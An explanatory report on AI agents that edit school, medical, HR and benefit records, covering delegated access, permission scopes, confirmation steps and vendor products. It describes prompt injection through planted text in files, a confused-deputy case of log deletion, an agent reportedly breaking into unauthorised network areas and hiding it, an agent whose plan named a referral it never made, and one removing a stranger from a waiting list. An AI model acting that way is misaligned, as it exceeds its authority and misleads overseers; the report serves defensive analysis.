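# AI agents that edit institutional records about people who did not consent

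## Institutional records, the people in them and the agents that edit them

Schools, hospitals, employers and benefit agencies keep files on people and act on them. A grade helps decide who graduates, a diagnosis code can get a patient an appointment, a performance rating affects who is laid off, and a status field in a benefit case starts or stops a payment. Historically, staff filled in these files themselves. Some institutions now let AI agents draft entries, propose them or make them directly, at the request of staff.

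An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling software tools, instead of only producing text. A teacher who asks a chatbot to word a comment on an essay still has to enter the mark. An agent can find the student, open the gradebook and enter it. For that it needs write access, which is permission to create, change or delete entries as opposed to only reading them. The database it writes to is the system of record, the one that the institution treats as the authoritative version of the facts about a person. (US law has a confusingly similar term. A "system of records", in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Privacy Law of 1974*, is any group of records from which a federal agency retrieves information by a person's name or identifier. An agency can hold the same fact in several of those and treat only one as authoritative.)

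The institution is the school, hospital, employer or agency that keeps the record and deploys the agent. The staff user is the teacher, clinician, HR officer or caseworker the agent acts for. The record subject is the person the record is about, who usually has no dealings with the agent.

### What one field can do

Yvonne Spain Light, an 88-year-old woman in Marietta, Georgia, lost her health cover because of one wrong code, according to her family's account in WSB-TV's *Woman mistakenly declared dead by Medicare left without coverage* (2026). When she left a rehabilitation home in March, staff coded her as deceased instead of discharged. Medicare, the federal health insurance mainly for older Americans, stopped paying, and so did her supplemental insurer. The family found out only in June, when another rehabilitation centre refused to take her after a hospital stay. She also lost a planned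 procedure to fit a medical device. The home's operator called it a clerical error, said it had been corrected, and added that "at no time was the resident's actual care, safety, or well-being affected." That may be true of her stay in the home, but the error did affect her care in June, when the other centre turned her away.

The Social Security Administration, which pays US retirement and disability benefits, also records some living people as dead. The agency receives more than three million death reports a year and says that less than one-third of 1 percent are wrong (*Social Security Provides Update about its Death Record*, 2025). At that rate, about 10,000 living people a year could be recorded as dead, and Kiplinger's *What Happens When Social Security Thinks You're Dead?* gives a figure of up to 12,000. In a story carried by Citydesk (2025), current and former employees of the agency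 said the consequences include closed bank accounts, rejected tax returns, halted benefits and removal from the voter roll. Many of those affected also lose their credit history, so they may fail a background check or be unable to rent a flat. Anyone who can edit these death records therefore has considerable power over the people in them. One employee said that in April 2025 someone without the required permissions had added roughly 6,000 immigrants to the records.

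*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy London man in his mid-twenties who was invited to a diabetic eye screening, although he had never had diabetes. His medical chart contained a false summary by Annie, a tool from the company Anima Health that reads incoming documents for doctors' practices and suggests codes and a summary to staff. He had gone to hospital around that time with severe tonsillitis. The summary instead recorded chest pain and shortness of breath, probably from coronary artery disease, along with type 2 diabetes and a list of drugs with doses. It also gave the hospital's location as "Health City". Annie only drafts entries, so it does less than many agents. The harm in this case was a needless letter and a worried evening, but a doctor treating him in an emergency might have trusted the heart disease diagnosis and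 the drug list.

A single wrong digit in a personnel file can harm the person it describes. On April 1, 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) told about 10,000 employees that they were losing their jobs. Seven of them sued, all alleging that their dismissal notices listed lower performance ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, than they had received. The ratings could matter because, according to the opinion in *Jackson v. Kennedy* in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, performance is one of four factors an agency uses to rank staff when it decides whom to keep. The workers also argue that low ratings made whole offices look weak, which led the department to target them for cuts. According to MedTech Dive, a trade publication, such data can also affect severance pay, interim health cover and later job prospects. The allegations have not been proved, but the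 judge let the Privacy Act claims go ahead in January 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *HHS Workers Advance Agency-Wide Layoff Proposed Class Action* (2026) reported, and the court's timetable runs to May 2027. Causation will be the hardest part to prove, since a wrong rating does less to explain a dismissal where the department closed an entire office.

Cole (2021), in *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)*, lists test scores, disciplinary accounts and mental health records among the things schools keep. But grades change most often, and even a small change can matter a lot if it takes a student below a threshold. For example, a student with a B in each of ten equally weighted courses has a 3.0 average. If one B is recorded as an F, the average drops to 2.7. The student then loses a scholarship that requires a 3.0 and, if the course was compulsory, cannot graduate without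 repeating it.

In all of these cases, somebody later used the field in making a decision, often in a different organisation. The legal term for a decision that takes something from a person, or refuses them something, is "adverse action". People tend to hear about the adverse action and then have to trace it back to the field.

### Three parties to one entry

Someone who asks an AI assistant to move a dentist's appointment gives the instruction, usually pays for the assistant, and misses the appointment if the assistant picks the wrong day. That person has good reason to check the change and will soon discover a mistake. Inside an institution, these roles belong to different parties. A caseworker instructs the agent, the agency pays for it, and a household loses money if the agent enters the wrong income. Any request for confirmation goes to the caseworker, who saves the same few minutes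 whether the figure is right or wrong. The household is short of money from the first month, while the agency may pay something later if the household complains and wins.

Adrienne Wells-Chapman of Atlanta was recovering from congestive heart failure when Social Security declared her dead. She lost benefits, ran up tens of thousands of dollars in medical bills and repeatedly contacted the agency without getting the entry fixed. "It was an error that I had nothing to do with," she said in WSOC TV's *Woman loses benefits after Social Security mistakenly declares her dead* (2026). Nothing in her account suggests that AI was involved, but her position would be much the same if it had been, because she played no part in making the entry and could not change it herself.

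The three parties are not necessarily opponents, since a doctor wants an accurate chart as much as the patient does. Clerks picked wrong codes long before language models existed, and a good agent might well make fewer mistakes than a tired clerk. The problem is that the people who choose the tool and judge whether it works notice the time it saves at once, but notice its errors late or never. Bringing in a vendor lengthens this chain of feedback. In London, the health service's representative attributed the false diabetes diagnosis to human error at the practice, and Anima Health did not answer Nolan's questions. TNW's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* makes a similar complaint about scribes, the tools that listen to a consultation and write the note. It describes a chain in which "no single link is obviously anyone's responsibility".

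*Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* described much of this in 1973. The US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) published the report, which came from a committee that Elliot Richardson had set up as HEW Secretary to study computer files on people. The committee noted that a bank has to keep dealing with its customers to keep its records accurate, which gives it a reason to treat them decently. People in government files can't go elsewhere if they are treated badly. The committee also used the word "bystander" for people who are harmed when several organisations share a computer system and someone else's part of it fails.

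### The bargain behind records law

Most members of the committee probably felt no great urgency when they first met in 1972. They heard more than 100 witnesses and changed their minds. Overall, they found that computers had made it much easier for record-keeping systems to affect people than for people to affect the systems.

The National Driver Register, one of their examples, was a federal list of people whose driving licences a state had refused or withdrawn, so that other states could avoid issuing them new ones. Because computer matching was cheap, most states checked all their applicants against the list, not only the suspicious ones. This produced some 5,000 possible matches a day. Manual screening cut them to about 500, of which about three quarters were right. The unintended result was that about 125 people a day might have to prove that no state had taken their licence away. At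 least one state put the entire burden of proof on the applicant.

The committee based its answer on an idea it called mutuality. A record about a person usually serves a purpose that the person and the institution share, so neither should control it alone. A patient cannot dictate a medical chart, for example, but the hospital should recognize the patient's interest in it. From this idea the committee derived five principles of fair information practice. No system of personal records may be secret. People must be able to find out what a record about them contains and how the institution uses it. They must be able to prevent information given for one purpose from being used for another without their consent. They must also be able to correct or amend a record about them. Whoever keeps the record must make sure the data are reliable for their intended use and take precautions against misuse.

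In effect, the committee proposed a bargain: institutions may keep files that people have no real power to refuse, and in return those people get notice, access, correction and security. Consent governs only the reuse of records, and even there the committee allowed exceptions where a law specifically provides for them.

The committee pointed to Social Security to show that the terms were workable. People could look up their earnings record and have it corrected, and the agency gave them notice and the chance of a hearing when it wanted to change the record itself. Wells-Chapman's experience with the same agency half a century later suggests how much people's ability to use such rights depends on someone answering the phone.

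The committee wanted one code for all automated files on people, public and private, with criminal penalties and damages. Congress instead passed separate laws. The Senate adopted the school records law in May 1974 as an amendment, by voice vote and without hearings, according to the law review article *The Buckley Amendment*. The law was so ambiguous that Congress amended it on December 31 of the same year, according to the privacy group EPIC. It was still clearly meant to let parents learn what information schools were using to make decisions about their children, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)*. The Privacy Act, also of 1974, came closest to the committee's code but bound only federal agencies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974* says that imprecise wording and a thin legislative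 history have made the act hard to apply. Gellman (2025), in *Fair Information Practices*, traces an international consensus on the same principles back to the late 1970s and finds that they underlie many national privacy laws.

Four laws matter most for the records in question:

- **FERPA** (1974) covers education records at schools and colleges that receive money from the US Department of Education.
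- **The Privacy Act** (1974) covers records that US federal agencies keep on citizens and permanent residents and look up by name or identifier.
- **HIPAA**, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (1996), covers identifiable health information at health insurers, most US care providers and the contractors who handle it for them.
- **The GDPR**, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (in application since 2018), covers nearly all handling of personal data by public bodies and companies in the EU. Britain kept a close copy when it left.

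The European law covers all four kinds of record, but the three American laws leave some records out. None of them covers a private employer's personnel file or, as a rule, a food-benefit case at a state agency, so these are left to state law and the rules of each programme. Europe also has standing data protection authorities, whereas the 1973 committee doubted that the United States needed a single agency to regulate every system, or that the public would support one.

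Congress has changed the rules on government records in response to new technology before. By the 1980s, agencies were routinely comparing databases to catch fraud and overpayment, and a Senate subcommittee learned that people were losing benefits because of unverified matches. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia summarises it, requires a federal agency to verify a match independently before taking adverse action, and to give the person notice and a chance to contest it.

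The older terms have two weaknesses when applied to AI agents. First, the committee saw no evidence that a computer could take over anything people had not specifically programmed it to do, but an AI agent can work out its own steps from a one-line request. Second, access and correction help only people who know there is something to look for. This weakness was there from the start, and the committee itself warned that a person might never discover that a piece of recorded information was causing his difficulties.

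### The stages of a single change

Suppose a caseworker asks an agent to update a household's income. The change has up to eight stages, and institutions skip some of them.

1. **Access.** The institution gives the agent a way into the system of record. Under delegated access, the agent acts with permissions lent to it by the caseworker's own account.
2. **Permission in law.** The institution needs a legal basis for handling the data, and consent is only one of several.
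3. **Entry.** The agent selects a person, a field and a value, and can get any of them wrong.
4. **Check.** The caseworker gives sign-off, meaning approval before the entry takes effect. In the London case a member of staff did spot the false summary and began to correct it, then got distracted and saved the original version.
5. **Log.** The audit log lists who or what read or changed the record, and when. A provenance record attached to the entry itself gives its author, its inputs and its checker. The words "generated by Annie AI" on the summary let the London patient trace his diabetes to its source.
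6. **Notice.** The institution tells the record subject about the change, or about the agent, or neither. The London patient learned of his from the screening letter and a nurse who doubted the diagnosis. Many elderly or less literate patients might never have known, a health service employee told Nolan.
7. **Correction.** The person asks to see the entry and disputes it. Even a successful correction may not reach everyone who already has a copy.
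8. **Remedy.** Someone answers for the harm, or no one does. The dismissed health workers are asking for at least $1,000 each, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Jackson v. Kennedy*, and under the Privacy Act they must show that the agency kept inaccurate records intentionally or willfully.

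## How an agent gets access and makes a change

The language model inside an agent cannot open a chart or a gradebook by itself. A program around it gives the model a list of tools, such as "search for a patient" or "create a medication order", and the fields each tool accepts. When the model replies with the name of a tool and values for its fields, the program sends the matching request to the database's interface and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model writes a final answer or reaches a limit on steps.

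### From a request to a changed field

In *PhysicianBench*, Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 100 medical tasks and published most of the steps of one run. The agents worked with disguised copies of real patient records on a test server that uses FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard that the major commercial chart systems support. They had nine tools for searching the chart, four for creating entries and one for saving a file, and made an average of 27 tool calls per task.

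In the published run, a doctor asks the agent to review the treatment of a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands make too little hormone. The model, Claude Opus 4.6, starts with a short plan: get her details, diagnoses, drugs, test results and vital signs. It searches for her by record number and gets one match. (A search by name can return several people, and then the model has to choose.)

Next the agent reads the file, but it sees only what it requests, so it can miss a diagnosis that is in the chart. Its first search for her diagnoses had a limit of 20 entries and returned 20. A later search with a higher limit returned 47. The program also cut off any reply longer than 10,000 characters and instructed the model to narrow its search.

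To change something, the model fills in a structured request. This invented one orders a drug:

```
POST /MedicationRequest
{
  "resourceType": "MedicationRequest",
  "status": "active",
  "intent": "order",
  "subject": { "reference": "Patient/20417" },
  "medicationCodeableConcept": { "text": "Hydrocortisone 5 mg tablet" },
  "dosageInstruction": [ { "text": "One tablet every evening" } ]
}
```

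- `POST` asks the server to create a new entry. `GET` would ask it to read one.
- `resourceType` gives the kind of entry, here a medication order.
- `status` says whether the order is in force. The value "draft" would leave it waiting.
- `intent` separates a real order from a mere proposal or plan.
- `subject` is the patient, by the database's own number. One wrong digit puts the order in somebody else's chart.
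- `medicationCodeableConcept` is the drug. Real systems usually add a code from a standard list.
- `dosageInstruction` says how much to take and when.

The server returns the stored entry or an error. In the test, the model received any errors and could correct the request and try again. A successful response means the request had the right form and the account had permission. The server cannot detect that the doctor meant a different patient.

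The agent's final message to the staff user is separate from its actions and may not match them. In the published run, the agent's written plan named an urgent cardiology referral, but the agent never sent the request to create it. A doctor who read only the plan would have thought the patient was on a waiting list.

The tools also determine which changes are possible. None of the tools in this test could edit or delete an existing entry. If a doctor had asked for half the dose, the agent could only have added a second order and left the old one active.

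Personnel systems work in much the same way. The product guide from Workday (2026), which sells HR software, includes a sample agent that changes a worker's business title. The agent has one tool that reads worker data with a GET request, one that submits the new title with a POST request, and one that checks its authorization.

Some agents click and type on the screen as a person would, instead of using the database's programming interface. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the standards body OpenID Foundation, South (2025) warns that such agents bypass every control built into that interface. The system of record can hardly distinguish their clicks from the staff user's.

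### Whose account the agent uses

A server checks which account sent the request before it accepts a change. An agent can use the staff user's account or its own.

Under delegated access, the HR officer signs in and sees a page for approving or refusing the agent's access. If the officer clicks "Allow", the agent receives a token, a temporary pass that it attaches to each request. Workday's tokens last one to four hours. This method, OAuth, is also how people share their own calendar or photos with consumer apps. In an institution, the staff user who clicks "Allow" is opening up other people's files, and the consent step does not include the people those files describe.

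Workday calls this arrangement delegate mode. The agent can take an action, such as changing a title, only if the officer has the right to take it and the administrator has switched on that skill for the agent and for the officer's group. The agent therefore can't do anything that the officer couldn't do by hand. The system records that the agent made the change on behalf of the officer.

Many staff users simply give the agent their password, or run it on a computer where they are already logged in. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes sharing credentials with agents as a common pattern. The agent then has all the user's permissions, and the system attributes the agent's changes to the user alone. South calls this impersonation and wants to replace it with tokens that name both the user and the agent.

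A separate account suits an agent that runs in the background, for example every night or in response to an event. Workday calls this ambient mode. An administrator sets the account's permissions, which don't depend on any person's own permissions. The main advantage is that the account can have much narrower access than any employee. But the system records changes as made by the agent alone, so finding out who wanted them requires looking elsewhere.

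An agent's account can also have more permissions than the person instructing it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026, by the Australian Signals Directorate with five other security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain) calls this the "confused deputy" problem. In one of its scenarios, a company lets an agent install software updates on all its machines. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it. Similarly, a teaching assistant who is not allowed to change final grades could ask an agent with that permission to change them.

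For work that a staff user requests, delegated access with both names on the token is probably the safest of these arrangements for the record subject. It keeps the agent within one person's authority and leaves an identifiable person to ask about the entry. But both names have to reach the final system. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to other software. MCP originally had no authentication, and its developers have since adopted OAuth. In late 2025, however, South found that MCP still had no full standard for the last step, where the connecting server logs in to the final system. Developers often wrote their own solution, so the final system may receive both names at one institution and only one at another.

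### Permissions sized for a person

Delegated access is only as narrow as the permissions of the staff user, and institutions usually set those generously. Canvas, a widely used course system, has a setting called "Grades - edit". According to Instructure's *Grades*, a page by the company that makes Canvas, this one setting lets a user:

- add and change grades in the gradebook, and open its history;
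- change grades and write comments in SpeedGrader, the marking tool;
- create and modify grading schemes;
- view quiz statistics and, with another setting, moderate quizzes;
- view data on individual students and search the log of grade changes, again with further settings.

A teacher needs most of this in the course of a term. An agent that has to enter one late essay mark needs almost none of it, but the setting has no version for one student or one assignment. The grading scheme is the most worrying item, because it turns percentages into letters. If an agent raises the cut-off for a B from 80 to 83 in a scheme that a course uses, every student with an 81 drops a letter, although nobody has touched a single mark. (Changing a course's own scheme takes one more permission, which many teachers may have.)

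Such broad permissions were tolerable because people are slow and tend to notice when something looks odd. A teacher who needs 20 seconds to change a mark can change 180 in an hour, while an agent that sends one request per second can change 3,600. A teacher who misreads a column may well become suspicious after the fifth student, but an agent that makes the same mistake may have changed the marks of the whole year group by then.

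People also usually do a job in the obvious way, but NIST warns that agents with broad access may try several routes to a goal and use data or tools that nobody expected. Even an agent with tight limits might find a forgotten password and use it to get more access. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance account of an OpenAI agent that broke into non-public parts of a government network while researching public health spending in Australia. The network had information on the national health programme. No administrator had given the agent access to those parts, and it then appeared to hide what it had done.

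The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving an account only the access its task requires. This is harder with agents than with older software, because their appeal is that nobody has to specify the steps in advance. South acknowledges that approving a flexible agent's actions beforehand conflicts with least privilege. An administrator who doesn't know which files the agent will need is tempted to give it access to all of them.

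### Limits that institutions can build in

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Few changes to a medical chart or a benefit case fit that description. The advice is not binding, and institutions that still use agents to edit such records can limit them in several ways.

**Narrow scopes** restrict an agent to certain tools and certain records. The sample agent from Workday can change a business title but has no tool for changing pay. It can still give someone the wrong title. A scope can also limit how long access lasts. Sean Kelly, chief medical officer of the security company Imprivata, suggested to Bettelheim that hospitals give agents credentials that work for one task and a set period. The institution should check permission again at each request, because an agent checked only at start-up may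 continue to use rights it has since lost.

**Field-level bans** put certain fields off limits, such as diagnoses or final grades. Workday already checks permissions field by field when an agent acts for a user. A ban protects the structured field well but doesn't cover free text. An agent that cannot add diabetes to the list of diagnoses may still write "patient has diabetes" in a note, and the next reader, human or machine, may copy it into the list. Bans also become outdated when a vendor adds a new field.

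**Confirmation steps** make the agent wait for a person to approve a change. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends human approval before an agent deletes critical records, and says that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. Confirmation can stop any error that the staff user recognises, but staff who get too many requests may approve them without checking. NIST compares this to a known trick in which attackers send login prompts until the victim approves one to make them stop. A later section covers how well staff check in practice. Letting routine changes through and asking only about unusual ones would partly address the problem, but somebody has to define "unusual" correctly.

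**Caps on bulk edits** can limit an agent's changes per minute or in total. A cap per minute slows a runaway agent so that staff have time to notice. A cap on the total is stricter. South proposes credentials that stop working after a fixed number of operations, to limit the damage even if nobody switches the agent off in time. With a cap of 20, a misread column harms at most 20 students instead of 3,600. Caps do less to protect each individual, since one wrong edit is enough to stop a household's benefit.

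**Staged changes** go into a holding area and take effect when a reviewer releases them. The reviewer can see the old and new values side by side, and software can reject impossible values, such as a discharge date before the admission date, but plausible mistakes get past these checks. A staged change can also be outdated by the time it is released. If a caseworker corrects a household's income on Tuesday and then releases a change that an agent prepared on Monday, the release may restore the old figure.

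**Rollback** restores the earlier value after an error. It works only if the system has kept that value and someone notices the mistake. It cannot undo what people have already done because of the wrong entry, such as sending a letter or awarding a scholarship to another student. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discusses a case in which an AI assistant got its user into gym classes by making changes in the booking system. The assistant also removed another customer, the equivalent of a record subject, from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it.

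These limits partly make up for each other's weaknesses. For example, a cap limits the damage from a careless approval, and a narrow scope leaves less to roll back. None of them reliably catches a single plausible but wrong value in a field the agent is allowed to edit.

### Misleading text in the file

Agents read material that outsiders have written. A school file contains student essays and letters from parents, a hospital chart contains faxes from other clinics, and a benefit case may contain a complaint from a former partner. The model receives all this as text in the same input as the staff user's request, so it may treat a sentence in a document as an instruction and act on it. When someone plants such an instruction deliberately, security researchers call it "prompt injection".

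Misleading text in an outside document can undermine the assumption behind account permissions, that the account's owner decides how to use them. The request still reaches the database from an approved agent with a valid token. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that actions under a trusted identity produce logs that look legitimate. It recommends that developers rank sources of text by trust and filter incoming text, but says these controls only partly reduce the risk. Institutions should therefore assume that some misleading text will get through, and limit what an agent can change after reading an outside document.

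The text can harm someone who did not write it. A student might try to improve a grade, but a hostile relative's letter could also damage the file of someone who never saw the letter.

### Agents that nobody approved

All of the limits above depend on the institution knowing about the agent. Bettelheim reports that in a survey for Imprivata, 72% of health industry leaders said AI tools or agents were being deployed without formal IT approval. The survey covered 250 security and AI strategy officials, and 28% of health organisations already had agents in production. Imprivata sells digital security, so it has an interest in alarming results, and the question covered AI tools of every kind, many of which cannot write to a chart. Still, the survey suggests that hospitals' lists of approved agents are incomplete.

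In 2024, a meeting assistant from the company Otter needed only an old recurring calendar invitation to join a doctors' meeting at a hospital in Ontario. Nobody at the meeting had to approve it. The assistant transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom had left the hospital. It didn't change any patient's chart.

An unapproved agent that edits records will probably use a staff member's login, since it has no account of its own and no registered list of skills. In the system of record, its edits will look like those of a staff member, such as a nurse, working very fast. Field-level bans and caps that apply only to registered agents won't affect it. Limits that apply to every account would, as would a check that flags 500 edits in ten minutes, whoever appears to be making them.

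### Work on common standards

Most of the technical parts already exist. Besides OAuth, NIST points to SPIFFE, which gives software an identity that other systems can verify cryptographically, and to Rich Authorization Requests, which let an agent ask for permission to do something specific, such as change one mark. An ordinary token might only allow the agent to edit grades in general. A standard can convey a narrow permission, but the system of record has to enforce it, and a system whose narrowest permission is "Grades - edit" can't do so without a redesign.

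NIST itself is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. One open question is whether an agent should have a lasting identity or a new one for each task, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. A lasting identity makes it easier to spot an agent that keeps making mistakes, while one tied to a task leaves less for a thief to reuse. NIST's paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has published a summary of them, but its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still lists a draft project description as a future step.

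The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, hosts a draft on the same problem. The July version of *AI-Auth* (2026) would require a user to delegate authority to an agent that acts for them, and would preserve the user's identity for permission checks and audit trails. Vendors don't have to follow it because it is a draft. In March, members of the OpenID Foundation's community group on identity for AI sent NIST their views on threats in *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026).

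Delegation between agents is further from a solution. A hospital's agent might hand the billing part of a task to a second agent from another company. South argues that permissions should shrink at each handover, and that the last system should be able to verify the whole chain back to the person who started it. Methods for this exist, but some let an agent issue a narrower pass without contacting the original issuer. If the staff user then withdraws permission, there may be no immediate way to cancel the passes further down the chain.

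Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) go further than most in *Who Governs the Machine?*, proposing that agents hold no access between tasks. They also point out that better identity checks do not prevent a series of individually permitted steps from producing a result that nobody approved. Suppose an agent learns that a family has moved, closes the family's benefit case in the old county and opens an application in the new one. The caseworker may be entitled to take each step, and every token may be valid, but the family gets no money until the new county decides.

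## What agents may change today in schools, clinics, HR departments and benefit offices

An agent can change only what its account permits, and most vendors restrict their own agents further. Their help pages and release notes are usually a better guide to these restrictions than their advertising.

### A scale of authority

Agents differ in how much they do before a person has to act. Five levels cover the products on sale in 2026:

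1. **Read only.** The agent searches the file, then answers a question, summarises or flags a problem. It leaves the record as it was.
2. **Draft.** The agent writes text, such as a note on a visit, which the staff user edits and files.
3. **Propose for sign-off.** The agent fills in a specific change, for example a monthly income of $1,850, and the system saves it once the staff user approves.
4. **Write and report.** The agent saves the change and then tells the staff user, who can reverse it if the system allows that.
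5. **Write unattended.** The agent saves changes on a schedule or in response to an event, and nobody looks at them one by one.

The same agent can work at different levels in different tasks. During one medical visit, it may read test results, draft a note and propose an order. The step from proposing to writing matters most to the record subject, because until then an entry takes effect only if a person approves it. Agents can still cause harm at the lower levels. For example, a doctor who relies on a summary that omits an allergy may prescribe the wrong drug, even though the agent has not changed the record.

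The word "autonomous" is a poor guide to an agent's level, because vendors generally use it for agents that work through several steps without further prompting. These agents may still stop before saving anything.

### Schools

Instructure released its IgniteAI Agent for Canvas to administrators in the United States and Latin America in January 2026, and to instructors there soon afterwards. Instructure (2026) says that by then, administrators at hundreds of institutions had used it. Staff type a request, and the agent carries it out through more than 500 of Canvas's programming interfaces (Instructure, *IgniteAI Agent for Canvas*, 2026).

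Instructure states in documentation from April 2026 that the agent "won't modify grades in the Gradebook", though it presumably has enough access to do so. The company lists this as an intentional limit, separate from the things the agent can't do yet. It explains in one sentence that grading must be handled with the "utmost sensitivity".

Instructure's *Why You'll Love IgniteAI Agent*, a marketing page from June, claims more broadly that the agent "can do anything you can do in Canvas". The help page *How do I start a conversation in IgniteAI Agent* lists grades among the things the agent helps staff to manage, which may only mean looking them up. Neither page mentions the ban. It probably still stands, because a specific limit is more credible than a slogan, but a school that relies on the ban should try the agent on a test course first.

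Instructure also describes approval in two ways. Its *IgniteAI features coming to Canada* (2026) says that no action takes effect without the user's approval. The June marketing says that the agent "checks in at key points" so that the user can approve the work, but those points may not cover every action. If every action does need approval, the agent only proposes changes.

The ban covers little beyond the gradebook, so the agent can still move due dates, put students into groups and create quizzes. In a course that deducts marks for late work, a wrong due date can lower a student's score even though nobody edited the score.

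Instructure has a separate AI tool for grading, called Grading Assistance, which became generally available on April 18, 2026. When an instructor opens a student's essay and clicks "Auto-Evaluate", the tool fills in a rating and a comment for each criterion in the rubric, the course's scoring guide. The instructor can change them before clicking "Submit Assessment". This is also a proposal for sign-off, and Instructure's *How do I use the IgniteAI Grading Assistance for SpeedGrader* says that instructors must review everything before submitting. It also says that the tool doesn't check whether an essay's facts are true or its sources credible, and that it has only limited defences against attempts to manipulate the grading. Such attempts could include instructions planted in an essay.

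Teachers who want an agent to enter grades directly can use a third-party connector. Independent developers have published several that link Canvas to general assistants such as Claude. One of them, canvas-mcp, has up to 128 tools, according to Glama's *Canvas MCP Server*. One tool grades many submissions at once, and its sample request is "Grade these 10 students". For jobs of 30 or more items, the developer suggests that the agent run a small program instead. The developer puts Canvas's limit at about 700 requests in ten minutes, which would allow up to about 4,200 marks an hour if each mark takes one request.

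A rival connector, canvas-lms-mcp, has 52 tools that write to Canvas (Glama's *Canvas LMS MCP Server*). One of its sample requests is to give Alice's essay a B+ with feedback. One tool applies a grading scheme, which sets the cut-offs for letter grades, to an entire course. The developer warns that the connector cannot restore anything it deletes. Operators can remove nine irreversible delete tools, which are on by default, but doing so leaves the grading tools in place. Composio's *Canvas MCP server for AI agents and assistants* describes a larger commercial connector, with 573 tools, that can also grade submissions.

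These connectors belong at "write and report". Canvas saves the grade when the model calls the tool, unless the connector or the teacher's chat program asks for confirmation first. Since version 1.12, canvas-mcp has asked for confirmation before every deletion. Since version 1.13, a copy that serves several people over the web has been read-only unless its operator lists the write tools it may use. An AI grading product may not need a connector, because Canvas has an official way for external tools to return scores to the gradebook (Instructure's *Grading*).

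It is unclear how many teachers use any of this. *Higher Ed's AI Integration Overhyped, New Data Shows* (Palmer, 2026) reports that no AI tool made the top 100 in Instructure's first analysis of the external tools colleges had integrated into Canvas. That analysis probably missed connectors that run on a teacher's own computer. Some schools also use AI to rate academic and soft skills on report cards that move away from A–F grades, according to The 74's *The schools turning to AI to rate students beyond standard grades* (2026).

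Some universities are restricting the personal access tokens that connectors usually use to log in. A token is a string of characters that works like a password. The University of Missouri issues tokens only in rare cases, because they let software, including AI agents, change any grade the holder can change (University of Missouri System's *Canvas user API token policy*). The changes appear under the holder's name, and the holder is responsible for them. The university's security office adds that tokens can't be restricted to particular permissions and offer "limited audit visibility" (University of Missouri System's *UM Information Security justification for disabling Canvas API Tokens*). University System of New Hampshire's *Canvas* describes nearly the same policy.

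Instructure began requiring a stated purpose for each new token in October 2025, partly because of growing AI use (AlexisNast, 2025, *Strengthening Security in Canvas*). The University of Missouri System expects the company to abolish tokens in the first half of 2027. The connectors may still work after that, since canvas-lms-mcp can already log in with a key that the institution issues, but the institution would at least have to agree.

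### Clinics

Epic and Oracle, which both make electronic chart systems, sell AI tools that prepare much of the paperwork for a visit, which the clinician then signs. Epic's AI Charting drafts notes and orders for approval. A newer Epic tool, Ergo Visit, compiles and summarises what is already in a patient's record without changing it. Hughes (2026) reported in *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* that Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first health system to go live with Ergo Visit, and that five doctors elsewhere were piloting it.

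Oracle's Clinical AI Agent drafts notes as well. In August 2026 it gained chart review, dictation and automated coding of professional fees (Pennic, 2026, *Oracle Health Launches Automated Coding, Dictation, and AI Chart Review*). The agent proposes fee codes based on the conversation between doctor and patient, and the doctor decides which code to enter. Oracle says that note drafting has saved US physicians more than 400,000 hours in nearly two years, but it doesn't disclose how it calculated this (Mboizi, 2026, *Oracle Expands Health Clinical AI Agent With Coding and Chart Review*). The hours saved are not evidence that the notes are accurate, a question covered in a later section.

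Hospitals can also build their own agents with Epic's Agent Factory, which requires no programming. HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026) calls the early examples autonomous, but most of them summarise:

- At Advocate Health, an agent reads a patient's history, drugs and progress notes and writes a summary for the pharmacist who verifies medication orders.
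- At ECU Health in North Carolina, an agent summarises charts for nurses who arrange transfers. The health system says this saves about 20 hours of chart review a week and has produced no hallucinations.
- Another ECU agent prepares summaries for meetings about discharging patients. Staff found them too long at first, and ECU changed the agent's instructions.

Such summaries count as "read only" unless someone saves them to the chart. If a hospital does save them, as the London practice did with its false diabetes summary, the agent is drafting entries.

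Other agents at Advocate come closer to acting alone. They automate parts of scheduling infusions (treatments given through a drip) and messaging patients through Epic's MyChart portal. A wrong appointment time could make a patient miss treatment. HLTH reports that the agents reduce staff workload but doesn't mention who, if anyone, approves each booking or message.

*Heidi II Launches Autonomous Clinical Agents to Execute 10M Weekly Visit Tasks* (Pennic, 2026) describes agents from Heidi, a company that began with AI notetaking. The agents run on a schedule across a clinic's entire list of patients, looking for overdue screenings or tests. They also operate calendars, charts, portals and email by using the screen. Although the headline calls them autonomous and they run unattended, they produce drafts that a clinician must sign off before the results are saved. This check is weak when there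 are many drafts, and one scheduled run could leave a clinician with hundreds to approve at once.

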